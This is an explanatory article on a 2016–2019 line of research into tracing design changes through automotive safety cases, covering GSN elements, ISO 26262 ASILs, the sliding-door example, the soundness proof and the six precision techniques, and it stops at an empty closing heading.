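# Marsha Chechik and co-authors on how system changes affect automotive safety cases

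## Safety cases for car software and the proposal to manage them as models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Carmakers write one for a vehicle's electronics and software, but the software keeps changing as engineers fix bugs and add features. Between 2016 and 2019, a group at McMaster University and the University of Toronto studied how to determine which parts of a safety case still hold after a design change and which parts engineers have to check again or rewrite. The group proposed treating the design, the safety standard and the safety case as models with explicit links between them, so that a program could trace a change from one to the next.

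Sahar Kokaly led the work and combined the main papers in a McMaster doctoral thesis, *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (Kokaly, 2019), supervised by Tom Maibaum at McMaster and Marsha Chechik at Toronto. Rick Salay, also at Toronto, was a co-author throughout, and Kokaly credits Salay with helping to shape the work. A 2016 position paper, co-written with Mehrdad Sabetzadeh, first set out the research agenda. Later that year, *A Model Management Approach for Assurance Case Reuse Due to System Evolution* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2016) presented a general method for tracing a change into an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can argue for any required property, such as security or privacy. Mark Lawford of McMaster then joined Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) for *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, in which they adapted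 the method to car safety cases and looked for ways to reduce its false alarms.

General Motors and two Canadian public bodies, the research council NSERC and Automotive Partnership Canada, funded the work. NSERC and General Motors supported the NECSIS project, which paid for Kokaly's doctorate. Kokaly also took a part-time job at General Motors in September 2016. The group therefore had close ties to a carmaker, though its running example comes from the safety standard rather than a General Motors car.

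### What a safety case contains

Safety cases can be very large. Kokaly mentions one for an air traffic control system with more than 500 pages and 400 referenced documents. In plain prose an argument of that size is hard to follow, so many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language. The group worked with four of its elements:

- A **goal** is a claim about the system, for example that a certain hazard cannot occur.
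- A **strategy** explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.
- A **solution** points to evidence, such as test results or a formal proof.
- A **context** states the conditions under which a claim holds. An aircraft may be safe to operate, but only within defined operating limits.

The diagram is roughly a tree, with the overall safety claim at the root and solutions at the leaves. Strategies split the claim into sub-goals. Context is attached to a goal or strategy and inherited by everything below it, so changing a single assumption near the top can cast doubt on a whole branch. The full notation also has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications, but the 2017 paper by Kokaly and colleagues leaves these out and treats assumptions as a kind of context.

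### ISO 26262 and the sliding door

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and it covers harm that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including their software, could cause. The group used the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), which by Kokaly's count has ten parts, more than 750 clauses and about 450 pages. ISO withdrew that edition in December 2018 and replaced it with the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which is still current. A further revision is under way: work on a new Part 2 began in October 2024, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Road vehicles*, and the draft of Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, reached the ballot stage in October 2026. The group's general method does not depend on any one standard, so the change of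 edition matters mainly for the refinements that use ISO 26262's own rules and tables.

Under the standard, engineers first analyse what could go wrong. They give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), and set a safety goal to prevent or mitigate it. The goal takes on the hazard's level, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal, down to those for specific hardware and software. A part with no safety role gets the label QM, for ordinary quality management.

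The ASIL determines how rigorous the work must be. For unit testing, the standard lists methods and how strongly each is recommended at each ASIL. If "highly recommended" means "required", as Kokaly interprets it, ASIL C requires three of the listed methods and ASIL D requires five.

High levels are expensive, but the standard lets engineers lower them through ASIL decomposition. If two sufficiently independent parts of the design each enforce the same safety requirement, engineers may split the requirement between them and give each part a potentially lower level. The lower levels are justified only as long as both parts exist and stay independent.

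The group's running example, a power sliding door, comes from Part 10 of the standard and illustrates decomposition. The hazard is that the motor, which the standard calls the actuator, starts to move the door while the car is going faster than 15 km/h, whether or not the driver asked for it. The safety goal is to avoid this. Two electronic control units share the task. One supplies the car's speed, and the other reads the driver's switch and powers the actuator only if the speed is 15 km/h or less.

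A redundant switch sits between the second unit and the actuator. It obtains the speed independently, has its own power supply, and opens the circuit whenever the car goes faster than 15 km/h, even if the control unit wrongly sends power to the actuator. This second barrier allowed Kokaly and colleagues to split an ASIL C requirement into a level B requirement on the control unit and a level A requirement on the switch. They chose this split from the schemes that Part 9 allows. They also added a goal to the safety case stating that the switch is sufficiently independent of the control unit.

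To make a cheaper vehicle, the manufacturer then removes the redundant switch, so only the control unit checks the speed. The claim that the switch opens above 15 km/h describes a part that no longer exists. The claim that the control unit withholds power above 15 km/h still makes sense, but someone should check that it is still true, and without the switch, the lower level B is no longer enough for it. The claim that the first unit sends accurate speed data to the second is unaffected. A careful reader can work this out by eye in a few minutes for a handful of claims, but the group wanted a method for safety cases with hundreds or thousands of them.

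### What a change costs

Kokaly and colleagues cite an interview study by Markus Borg, Jose Luis de la Vara and Krzysztof Wnuk (2016), which suggested that engineers spend an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact assessment, the work of finding out what a change affects. That is roughly one to two and a half forty-hour weeks, a real burden but not an enormous one, and Borg and colleagues describe the study in its subtitle as a preliminary analysis. The engineers seemed to have less trouble tracing a change into the source code than into requirements, specifications and test cases, and the three most senior engineers said that the systems were so complex that it was hard to understand them at all.

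de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) conducted a larger survey, *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, with 97 valid responses from practitioners in 28 countries and 16 application domains. The respondents had most often done the analysis entirely by hand. Their most frequent complaint was insufficient tool support, and none reported using one commercial tool for every type of evidence. The paper also points out that most safety standards prescribe impact analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it.

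The two studies are not fully independent, since Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk worked on both. The survey also reached people through industry forums, and those frustrated by the work may have been more likely to respond. Still, its finding on manual work fits an earlier survey of 52 practitioners, and Kokaly cites a 2018 survey on assurance cases in which practitioners again named change and missing tools as problems. Better methods matter for safety as well as for saving time. De la Vara and colleagues list the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket among the accidents that followed inadequate impact analysis.

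The group was not the first to look for a systematic method. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999), had already built one on GSN at the University of York, with funding from Rolls-Royce. Their process has five steps. The engineer

1. recognises that something in the world, such as a new regulation, a design change or surprising operating data, challenges the safety case;
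2. works out which elements of the diagram it challenges;
3. follows the links from those elements to find what else may be affected;
4. decides how to repair the argument;
5. carries out the repair from the highest damaged claim downwards.

A repair can cause damage of its own, in which case the engineer goes round again.

The rules for the third step are deliberately pessimistic. A change to a goal casts doubt on the goals above it, on whatever supports it from below, and on its relation to its context. A change to a context casts doubt on every element that inherits it. This damage is only potential, and the engineer decides which of it is real. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's trip system has to respond in under five seconds. An analysis of the code supports this claim by putting the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and so do tests in which the slowest response was 2.4 seconds.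 When the analysis tool is found to be flawed, the links from the analysis results lead up to the five-second claim and cast doubt on it. But the test results still support the claim, so the engineer could accept a weaker argument for the time being, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool.

Kelly and McDermid built software support for the process and called it vital for anything but trivial examples. Even so, they held that a tool could only prompt the engineer and could not do the assessment mechanically. They also noted that a GSN diagram does not record every dependency. If one safety analysis feeds into another, for instance, the engineer has to notice that before turning to the diagram. The diagram also doesn't show dependencies within the system design, such as when removing a switch alters the behaviour of a control unit two components away. Kokaly and colleagues later adapted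 Kelly and McDermid's propagation rules. Their additions were mostly models of the design and recorded links from the design to the safety case.

### The 2016 position paper

The idea of using models in this way came from a field called model management. Software engineers often describe one system with many models, such as a class diagram for its structure and a sequence diagram for its behaviour, and keeping these consistent becomes a job in itself. Model management handles whole models, and the links between them, with general operators:

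- *Slice* extracts the part of a model that is relevant to some criterion.
- *Match* finds the elements that two models have in common.
- *Diff* finds where two models differ.
- *Merge* combines two models, given their overlap.
- *Lift* takes an operation that works on one product and makes it work on a whole product line.

Each of these is general and needs a separate implementation for each type of model, since merging two class diagrams differs from merging two state machines. To keep track of the models, engineers can draw a megamodel, a model whose elements are models and whose links are the relationships between them.

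Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2016), in *Model management for regulatory compliance*, proposed applying this toolkit to compliance with standards. They presented the paper at a modelling workshop in Austin, Texas, that May. Kokaly's thesis reuses material from the paper, describes the ideas as Kokaly's own, and develops the proposal through an imaginary carmaker called SafeCar. SafeCar wants to know whether the way it manages the safety of its braking system complies with ISO 26262, and to certify that the braking system itself is safe.

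These are separate questions, and Kokaly's general model of compliance puts them on two levels. At the upper, process level, an assurance case is an argument that the company's way of developing software satisfies the standard. At the lower, product level, the company applies its process to one product, which yields safety requirements and "work products" such as test reports. The work products are then used as evidence in a second assurance case, which is an argument that the product meets the requirements. A company with an exemplary process could still build an unsafe brake, so the first argument cannot replace the second. The rest of the group's research is mostly about the product level.

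SafeCar's further wishes lead to six problems, which Kokaly numbers P1 to P6. The solution to P1 is a megamodel, and the other five require operators.

| Problem | SafeCar's situation | Proposed means | Outcome by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: make the links between standards, processes, products and assurance cases explicit | Trace the braking system to ISO 26262 | A megamodel | Solution proposed |
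| P2: reuse claims and evidence after a change | The standard or the braking system gets a new version | Match and diff, then an update that brings the other models into line | Solution for product changes |
| P3: extract the relevant parts of a standard or system | Check only the clauses on hazard analysis | Slice | Some groundwork |
| P4: comply with several standards for less effort | The infotainment system falls under a privacy and a security standard | Match, then merge | Future work |
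| P5: extend compliance from one product to a product line | Many car models share the same software | Lift | Future work |
| P6: relate standards to one another | A regulator compares the car standard with the one for avionics | Match and diff | Future work |

Kokaly supports the agenda by citing a 2010 study of Australian industry, in which Abdullah, Sadiq and Indulska identified four sources of trouble in managing regulations: frequent changes, weaknesses in the legislation, inconsistencies and overlaps. All except the weaknesses in the legislation have a counterpart in model management. The match operator, for example, searches for overlaps like those between two regulations. This analogy is a reason to think the toolkit fits the problem, but it does not show that the operators would give useful results on a 450-page standard written in prose.

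Kokaly acknowledges difficulties with both P4 and P5. For P4, someone has to establish that a "threat" in the privacy standard and a "threat" in the security standard are the same thing, which takes a great deal of human input. The simplest form of matching links elements that share a name, so it will go wrong wherever two standards use one word in different senses. It is also unclear how an assurance case for a merged standard would relate to the cases for the original ones. For P5, it is unclear what the arguments and evidence should look like when they have to cover every car in the range.

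The later work concentrated on P1 and P2. Kokaly suggests that the same operators could handle P4 and P6 once standards exist as models with explicit links between them, while P5 needs a more careful treatment of the differences between products. The group completed only half of P2. It worked out what happens when the product changes, as with the sliding door, and later built a software tool that handles such changes. Changes to the standard itself were still on Kokaly's list of future work in April 2019, four months after ISO had replaced the edition that the thesis uses.

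## How a system change is traced into the safety case, and what the method guarantees

Kokaly and colleagues published the general method in 2016, and it was adapted to GSN in 2017. Both versions start from a design change and mark every element of the safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". The group's main claim is that the method is sound, meaning it never marks an affected element "reuse". The published proof covers the 2016 version and depends on assumptions that a real project may not meet.

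### Recheck or revise

Kokaly uses the example of a car's headlights to explain the two kinds of impact. A subsystem called AutoLight turns the headlights on when an ambient light sensor reads less than 25 lumens. The safety case includes the claim that AutoLight does this, with test results as evidence.

Suppose engineers give AutoLight a new algorithm for turning on the lights. The claim still makes sense, but it may no longer be true, and the old test results don't apply to the new algorithm. The claim needs a recheck, which means the engineers keep its wording and run the tests again. Now suppose they remove the sensor and detect darkness in some other way. The claim then refers to a part that no longer exists, so someone has to rewrite it before anyone can say whether it is true. Both the claim and the test cases behind it need a revision, followed by a recheck.

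Rechecking an element takes less effort than revising it, and a computer can sometimes do it by rerunning a test suite or checking a formally stated property. For a claim, the engineer judges again whether the supporting arguments make it acceptable. For evidence, someone repeats the procedure that produced it, and for an argument, someone checks that its details still hold. If the recheck fails, the engineer may have to revise the element or change the design again.

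### The steps of the 2016 algorithm

The algorithm needs five inputs: the old design, the new design, the old safety case, the trace links between the old design and the safety case, and a list of the design elements that engineers added, deleted or changed. A trace link exists exactly when an element of the safety case mentions a design element by name. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

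1. It keeps the trace links that are still valid for the new design.
2. It slices the old design, starting from the deleted and changed elements, to find everything that depends on them.
3. It slices the new design in the same way, starting from the added and changed elements.
4. It follows the trace links from both slices into the safety case. The elements it reaches need at least a recheck.
5. It follows the trace links from the deleted elements alone. The elements it reaches need a revision.
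6. It expands both sets to include everything in the safety case that depends on them.
7. It writes the marks. "Revise" overrides "recheck", and whatever lies outside both sets gets "reuse".

The algorithm needs two slices because a deleted part exists only in the old design and an added part only in the new one.

The design is spread over several models, so the slicer first expands the set of affected elements inside each model, using rules for that type of model. It then follows the links between models and adds the elements in other models that depend on those already in the set. It repeats both steps until it finds no new elements. The process must end because each round can only add elements and the design has a finite number of them.

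In step 6, a claim depends on the argument that leads to it, and the argument depends on its premises and evidence. Dependence carries over from one link to the next, so doubt about a test result spreads upwards to the top claim. As written, the formula for this step in Kokaly's thesis collects the things a claim rests on instead of the things that rest on the claim. Kokaly's explanation in words, worked example and proof all use the upward direction, so this looks like a slip in the notation.

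### What changed in the GSN version

Kokaly and colleagues kept the slicing and tracing for GSN but changed the marking. In 2016 only a deleted element could lead to a revision, but from 2017 a modified element could too. Their example is a goal that mentions a function called RequestDoorOpen. If engineers rename it CommandDoorOpen, the goal uses a name that no longer exists, even though they have removed nothing from the car.

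Revisions also stopped spreading as revisions. In the 2016 version, a claim that needed rewriting passed the mark "revise" to every claim above it. In the 2017 version, only elements with a direct link to a deleted or modified part get that mark, and their neighbours get "recheck". This is more realistic, since an engineer who rewrites a subgoal often only has to confirm that the goal above it still follows. The group adapted the rules for finding the neighbours from Kelly and McDermid:

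| Element marked "revise" | Elements that then get "recheck" |
|---|---|
| Goal | The goals and strategies directly above and below it, and the solutions that support it |
| Strategy | The goals directly above and below it |
| Context | The elements it is attached to, and everything below them that inherits it |
| Solution | The goals it supports |

Except for context, these rules reach only one step. Two more rules then carry every recheck upwards as far as possible, from a subgoal through its strategy to the goal above, and from a solution to the goal it supports.

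The sources disagree on whether modified elements trigger a revision. The text of both the 2017 paper and the thesis says they do, but the thesis's pseudocode traces only deleted elements, as does its list of steps for the group's later software tool. A programmer who followed the pseudocode would mark the goal that mentions the renamed function as "recheck". The engineer would still look at the goal, but with the wrong idea of how much work to expect.

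### The sliding door, worked through

The sliding door has two control units: the speed unit, which supplies the car's speed, and the door unit, which powers the actuator. The 2017 list of changes has one entry, the deletion of the redundant switch. The safety case has six goals below the top one, and Kokaly and colleagues mark them as follows:

| Goal | Claim | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The speed unit sends accurate speed data to the door unit | Reuse |
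| B2 | The door unit does not power the actuator above 15 km/h | Recheck |
| B3 | The speed unit sends accurate speed data to the redundant switch | Revise |
| B4 | The redundant switch is open above 15 km/h | Revise |
| B5 | The actuator runs only when the door unit powers it and the redundant switch is closed | Revise |
| B6 | The redundant switch is sufficiently independent of the door unit | Revise |

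B3 to B6 all mention the switch, so they need rewriting or removing. The solutions that support them would contain information about the switch, so they get "revise" too. In total, eight elements get "revise" and four get "recheck". Under the propagation rules, the top goal (the actuator must not run above 15 km/h) needs only a recheck, though the 2016 version marked it "revise".

Kokaly also shows how the engineer might repair the argument, using the 2016 version of the example, which has no B6. There, each goal is also a formula about what holds at all times. The engineer deletes B3 and B4, confirms B2, and takes the switch out of B5. Three claims remain:

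- the door unit's speed reading always equals the car's real speed;
- the actuator has power only if that reading is 15 km/h or less;
- the actuator runs only if it has power.

Together they imply that the actuator never runs above 15 km/h. The proof still works after the change, but the car has lost its protection against a faulty door unit. The formulas don't reflect this loss because they assume that the door unit works correctly. The loss affects the ASILs, which Kokaly left out of this version for simplicity and the group addressed in 2017.

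#### Should B1 have been spared?

Kokaly and colleagues give inconsistent reasons for marking B1 and B2 differently. B2 gets "recheck" because it refers to the door unit, which the class diagram connects to the switch. B1 gets "reuse" because it "does not link to any system components". But B1 is about speed data going from the speed unit to the door unit, and a trace link exists wherever the safety case mentions a design element, so B1 should link to the door unit too. If the slice contains the door unit, step 4 reaches both B1 and B2, and B1 should also get "recheck".

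Kokaly's detailed slice of the door design does not remove the difficulty. It starts with the switch and adds the switch's attributes, methods and connections, then the sequence diagram messages that involve it. The second round adds the whole commands for opening and closing the door, since both test whether the switch is closed. The third round adds nothing. The door unit's class enters only in an optional tidying step, together with the speed unit, and Kokaly keeps that step separate because it can add elements that do not depend on the change. The door unit therefore flags both goals if it is in the slice and neither if it is not.

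The thesis chapter on the 2016 method gives a better reason for not flagging B1. Removing the switch affects whether the actuator has power and runs, but not the speed reading. If trace links led to individual attributes such as "powered" and "sensed speed", and the slicer could identify which of them the change affects, the method would flag B2 but not B1. Kokaly assumes that the slicer can do this.

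"Reuse" is therefore the right mark for the car, but the 2017 rules do not produce it when the links are to whole components. Kokaly later calls the 2017 marks "manual results", which may explain the mismatch, since people marking by hand can use what they know about the door. The error does no harm here, but it weakens the example as evidence that the rules would pick out the right goals without that knowledge.

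### Soundness and its proof

Let *I* be the set of safety case elements that a change really affects, and *F* the set that the method flags for recheck or revision. The method is sound if

*I* ⊆ *F*,

that is, if every affected element has a flag. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a method that flagged the whole safety case would also be sound. It is useful only if *F* is much smaller than the whole.

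To prove soundness, Kokaly needs a definition of impact that a program can work with. An element is "potentially impacted" if it depends on a safety case element that mentions a design element affected by the change. Since dependence includes an element's dependence on itself, this covers elements that mention the affected part directly. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a deleted or changed design element *y* affects a safety case element *x*, but *x* has no flag. There are three cases:

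1. *x* mentions *y*. The slice includes the elements it starts from, so it contains *y*, and the trace link from *y* leads to *x*.
2. *x* mentions some other design element that *y* affects. The slicer finds that element, and its trace link leads to *x*.
3. *x* depends on another safety case element that *y* affects. By the first two cases that element has a flag, and step 6 passes the flag on to everything that depends on it, including *x*.

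In each case *x* has a flag after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Kokaly's proof is for the 2016 version. In 2017, Kokaly and colleagues wrote that they had already shown the algorithm to be sound and left out the argument for lack of space. But the third case needs flags to spread along every dependency, and the GSN rules miss some. If a context mentions a part that the change affects but does not delete or modify, the context is marked "recheck", but the mark stops there because the two rules for spreading rechecks start only from subgoals and solutions. The goals that rely on the context can stay marked "reuse", even though all of them would be in doubt under Kelly and McDermid's rules. The same gap appears where one goal supports another directly, with no strategy in between. An engineer who found the context to be false would probably look at those goals next, and two extra rules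 would close the gaps, but the 2016 proof does not cover the GSN version as published. Kokaly lists checking soundness with a theorem prover, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, as future work.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that the trace links are complete. This is plausible if the safety case uses a formal language with fixed names, but less so if it uses ordinary prose, where an author may write "the backup barrier" and mean the redundant switch. Kokaly acknowledges that complete and correct links are not always available in practice, and suggests automated link discovery. The list of changes must also be complete. Where engineers have not kept one, Kokaly proposes using a program to compare the two designs.

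The slicer also has to find everything in the design that a change affects. Kokaly proves that the slicer for several models does this, provided that the slicer for each type of model is correct and the links between the models record every direct dependency. The guarantee for the safety case therefore depends on the slicer's guarantee, which depends on how carefully people built the models.

Finally, the original safety case must be complete and correct, which Kokaly takes to mean acceptable to the organisation that develops the system. If that organisation accepted a weak argument, the method can mark it "reuse" and carry the weakness into the new safety case.

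Even if all these assumptions hold, the proof leaves a gap because it concerns potentially impacted elements, whereas soundness is defined by the elements that a change really affects. Kokaly connects the two by stating that an element outside the definition of potential impact is guaranteed to be unaffected. This is an assumption about the world, and it can be false when a claim relies on something nobody wrote down.

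Suppose the speed unit calculates the car's speed from how fast the wheels turn, and the engineers tested it with only one wheel size. The manufacturer later fits larger wheels, which turn more slowly at the same speed. The unit now reports a speed that is too low, so the door can open above 15 km/h. If the safety case never mentions the wheels and the design models don't connect them to the speed unit, no chain of names and links leads from the change to B1. The method then marks B1 "reuse" even though B1 is false, and every step of the proof still holds. So in practice, "reuse" can only mean that the records contain no reason to recheck the element.

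### Additions and effects of the whole system

The group's soundness claim does not cover additions. The algorithm catches some of their effects, because if a new part influences an old one, step 3 finds the old part and step 4 leads to the claims about it. But an addition may also require claims that don't exist yet. If the manufacturer added a function that closes the door automatically, the door might trap a passenger's hand, and the safety case would need a new goal for that hazard. The method can only mark existing elements, so the engineer has to notice the missing goal.

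Kokaly leaves the handling of additions to future work, but separates additions developers know about in advance, such as optional features they can turn on or off, from unknown ones. Unknown additions are harder to handle because their links to the existing design are often unknown too. If a new part is a self-contained module with its own safety case, the engineer also has to combine its argument with the existing one.

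Properties of the whole system raise a different problem, because no single part is responsible for them. Kokaly's example is a claim that in 99.5% of collisions at 80 km/h no passenger dies, with crash tests as evidence. A new headlight colour would hardly affect this claim, but a change to the body might. Kokaly expects the method to be conservative. Any change affects the element "vehicle", which the claim mentions, so the claim is marked "recheck" every time. This causes some needless rechecks but misses nothing. It works only if the slicer traces from each part to the whole, and the simple class diagram rules in Kokaly's sliding door example do not. They trace from a class to its own contents and connections, and to attributes elsewhere that use it, but never from an attribute up to the class that owns it.

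Features can also interfere with each other. Kokaly imagines a second headlight subsystem, AutoOff, which turns the lights off if the driver has left them on after switching off the car. AutoLight may then turn them back on. The safety case may have separate claims about the two subsystems, and a change to one can make the claim about the other false. Kokaly accepts that in such cases the method is only as sound as the slicer. If the design models record no dependency between AutoLight and AutoOff, a change to AutoLight leaves the claim about AutoOff marked "reuse".

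## Six ways to flag fewer parts of the safety case by mistake

A method that misses no affected element can still waste much of an engineer's time by flagging unaffected ones. Suppose ten goals mention a part, and a change to that part affects only two of them. The 2017 algorithm flags all ten, because it uses only the fact that the goals depend on the part, not how they depend on it. Precision is the share of *F* that belongs to *I*, where *F* is the set of flagged elements and *I* is again the set of elements really affected. In this case it is two in ten. Kokaly similarly calls one sound method more efficient than another if it flags only a subset of what the other flags.

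Dropping a flag safely requires more information. Kokaly and colleagues proposed six techniques, T1 to T6, each of which uses additional knowledge about the change, the argument or the standard.

| Technique | Extra knowledge it needs | What it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| T1: finer trace links | Which words in a goal name which parts of the design | Rewriting within a goal |
| T2: type of change | Which kinds of change matter to each trace link | Goals and contexts to revise |
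| T3: logic of strategies | Whether a goal needs all its subgoals or only one | Rechecks |
| T4: harmless revisions | Which rewordings leave a goal's truth alone | Rechecks |
| T5: stronger evidence | Which changes to evidence only strengthen it | Rechecks |
| T6: ASIL rules | ISO 26262's rules and tables on ASILs | Rechecks |

### T1: finer trace links, and the one computed saving

In the base algorithm, a trace link leads to a whole goal. Goal B3, for example, mentions both the speed unit and the redundant switch, so a change to either one marks the entire goal "revise". With T1, each link leads to a single identifier, which is a name in the goal for something in the design. Removing the switch then marks only the words "redundant switch", and the engineer can keep the rest.

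T1 needs a safety case language in which a program can tell identifiers from ordinary text. Formal languages allow this, but Kokaly and colleagues concede that it may not be feasible for goals written in plain prose. The finer links must also cover everything the coarse ones covered, or the method is no longer sound.

To measure the benefit, the group wrote a formula for the work left after an assessment. In simple form it is

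cost = *V* × (*r* + *n*) + *K* × *c*

where *V* is the cost of a revision and *K* the cost of a recheck, *r* is the number of elements marked "revise", *c* is the number marked "recheck", and *n* is the number of identifiers to revise inside the marked goals and contexts. Kokaly and colleagues set *V* at 2 and *K* at 1. In the sliding door example, the base algorithm marks eight elements "revise" and four "recheck". The four goals among the eight contain 3, 3, 6 and 2 identifiers, 14 in all, so the cost is 2 × (8 + 14) + 4 = 48. With T1 only one identifier in each goal needs revision, and the cost falls to 2 × (8 + 4) + 4 = 28.

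The 42% saving depends almost entirely on counting identifiers and hardly at all on the effort assigned to a revision or a recheck. It would be 38% if a revision took no more effort than a recheck, and it would never exceed 46%, however much effort a revision took. Both versions flag the same 12 elements, so T1 does not improve precision in the sense of fewer false flags. The comparison also assumes that without T1 the engineer would spend effort on every name in a goal, including "vehicle speed", which has not changed. An engineer who knows that the switch has gone would probably find the relevant words quickly, and Kokaly's own repair of the argument removes B3 and B4 altogether, however many names they contain. For a later case study, Kokaly assumes that fine-grained links are unavailable and sets *n* to zero, which removes T1's benefit.

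The group did not estimate the effort required by the other five techniques. The 2017 paper cites lack of space, and the thesis adds only that they "can be assessed in a similar manner". The sliding door would have been a poor test for most of them anyway, because the change is a deletion that matters to every goal that mentions the switch, and it involves no renaming or stronger evidence.

### T2: changes that do not matter to a claim

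The base algorithm marks a goal "revise" whenever a part mentioned in it changes. T2 takes the kind of change into account. Suppose the class diagram gives the door a state that can be "open" or "closed", and one goal is the claim that the driver gets a warning if the door is open and the car is going faster than 15 km/h. Engineers now add a third state, "stuck". The base algorithm marks the goal "revise" because the door's state attribute has changed, although the goal concerns only open doors.

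T2 prevents this with a sensitivity table. For each type of model, the table lists the kinds of element and the changes each can undergo, such as adding a value to a list of states. A domain expert then records, for each trace link, the changes to which it is sensitive. If the link from the door's state to the goal is not sensitive to new values, the goal gets "reuse". (The table has to block the recheck as well as the revision, since the slice also contains the changed attribute.)

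The answer is the opposite if the goal is worded slightly differently and requires a warning whenever the door is "not closed". A stuck door then counts, so the goal covers a situation that nobody has tested. Kokaly and colleagues discuss this case and restrict T2 to goals that name specific states. They add that the "revise" mark would be useful here because it could lead the engineer to notice that there are no tests for a stuck door.

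The change can affect even the "open" goal. With two states, "open" and "not closed" mean the same thing. With three, a door jammed halfway may count as stuck instead of open, so the driver no longer gets a warning. The goal is still true as written, but it now covers fewer dangerous situations, so a higher goal that relied on it may be false. An expert who checked only the wording of the lower goal would miss this.

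### T3: AND and OR

The base algorithm passes a "recheck" mark from a subgoal to the goal above it regardless of how the argument connects them, while T3 considers whether the goal needs all its subgoals or just one. Under an AND strategy the goal needs all of them, so doubt about any subgoal casts doubt on the goal. Under an OR strategy one true subgoal is enough. Kokaly and colleagues imagine that the sliding door's top goal rests on B1 to B6 through an OR strategy and that all six are true. If a change marks B5 and B6 "recheck", the other four still make the top goal true, so it doesn't need a flag.

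This works only for strategies with a fixed logical meaning, not for those in free prose. It does not help with the real sliding door argument, which uses AND. The logic is sound, but a safety case usually offers two lines of support because neither is quite convincing alone. Kelly and McDermid's reactor claim, for example, rested on both a code analysis and a set of tests. Suppose an engineer gives each of two independent arguments a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1%. If a change invalidates one of them, the chance that the claim has no sound support rises to 10%, but T3 still marks the claim "reuse".

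Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can fall in this way and leave the problem to future work. Their method treats each goal as either true or false, so it cannot represent a claim that has become less certain. The 1% in the example may also be too optimistic, since the two arguments may share a weakness. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2026) that the usual tree diagram does not show how a single factor can undermine confidence in several branches at once.

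### T4 and T5: renamed parts and stronger evidence

Normally, engineers must recheck every goal they revise. T4 drops the recheck when the revision cannot affect whether the goal is true. For example, if engineers rename the redundant switch "extra switch", B3 needs new wording, but its claim is still as true as before. The same applies to correcting spelling, changing capitalization or translating the text into another language. A new name must not clash with an existing one, and engineers must use it consistently in both the design and the safety case.

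T4 needs an extra column in the sensitivity table that records whether each type of change can affect a goal's truth. However, a new name often comes with new behaviour. If RequestDoorOpen becomes CommandDoorOpen because the function no longer waits for permission, someone has to enter both changes in the list. If the list contains only the renaming, T4 will skip a recheck that the goal needs. The group's cost formula would also understate T4's benefit. It does not count an element marked "revise" again as a recheck, so the saving would appear only among the neighbouring elements.

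T5 applies similar reasoning to evidence. Suppose B1 claims that the speed data are accurate 90% of the time, and tests showed 90% accuracy before a change and 100% after it. The base algorithm would recheck B1 because its evidence has changed, even though the new result still supports the claim. T5 uses another table, which lists the possible changes to each type of evidence and records whether each link from evidence to a goal is sensitive to them.

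But a higher score is not always stronger evidence. If the old figure came from a thousand test runs and the new one from ten, the claim has lost support. A unit that was accurate only 80% of the time would pass all ten runs about once in nine attempts. An expert filling in the table would have to consider how the tests were done as well as the result. T5 also saves only the work of rechecking the goal, since someone must already have rerun the tests to know that the evidence improved.

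### What rests on the expert's tables

T2, T4 and T5 all remove flags based on an expert's judgement. Let *X* be the set of elements whose flags the tables remove. If the base method was sound, the new version is sound only if *X* and *I* have no element in common, that is, if the expert was right every time. Kokaly and colleagues state this condition for each of the three techniques. The assumptions behind the original proof concern whether the records are complete, while this one concerns judgements about meaning, which can easily go wrong, as the "stuck" door shows.

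If the expert wrongly records that a change matters, an engineer does an unnecessary recheck. Wrongly recording that a change doesn't matter is more dangerous, because a false claim is then marked "reuse" and nobody has a reason to look at it again. The table in the T2 example makes this second error the easier one to make, because it lists the changes to which a link is sensitive, so an entry the expert forgets removes a flag. If the table instead listed the changes that don't affect a link, a forgotten entry would cause only an unnecessary recheck.

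The tables also take a lot of work to build and maintain. A safety case with 1,000 trace links and ten kinds of change would need 10,000 judgements, though many would be routine. Entries can also go out of date. If someone rewords "open" as "not closed", the old entry for that link becomes wrong. The group did not estimate how much work the tables take, and the cost formula leaves it out. The formula also counts every lost flag as a saving, even if the flag was correct.

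### T6: the standard's own rules

The base algorithm ignores ASILs. T6 works out which ASILs a change affects, using ISO 26262's tables of methods and its rules for passing on and splitting ASILs.

In one example, engineers drop the back-to-back test, which compares the behaviour of the model with that of the code, from the unit testing that supports B1. ASIL C requires this test but ASIL B does not, so the remaining evidence supports only level B. The claim and the top goal still stand, but neither has the evidence that its level requires. With T6, the engineer can deal with the levels without rechecking the claims.

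The other example removes the redundant switch, so B2, the claim about the door unit, has to go back from level B to C. T6 therefore marks B2's level for revision, along with the evidence for B2 and a context element. Ideally, the engineer would add the back-to-back test to bring the evidence up to level C.

In this example T6 adds work, although Kokaly and colleagues present it as a way to reduce rechecks. B2 still needs its recheck and two more elements need revision, so the group's cost formula would give a higher result than before. The extra flags are right, though. Without them, an engineer could confirm that B2 is true and never notice that the evidence is too weak for its new level. T6 therefore corrects an omission in the base method, which is arguably more useful than saving work. It also records a loss of rigour in a claim that is still true, which is similar to the loss of confidence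 that T3 ignores.

T6 relies on the standard rather than on an expert's view of each link, so its assumptions are easier to check. Its tables come from the standard's 2011 edition, so anyone using T6 today would have to compare them with the 2018 edition.

### Failure probabilities and checkable claims

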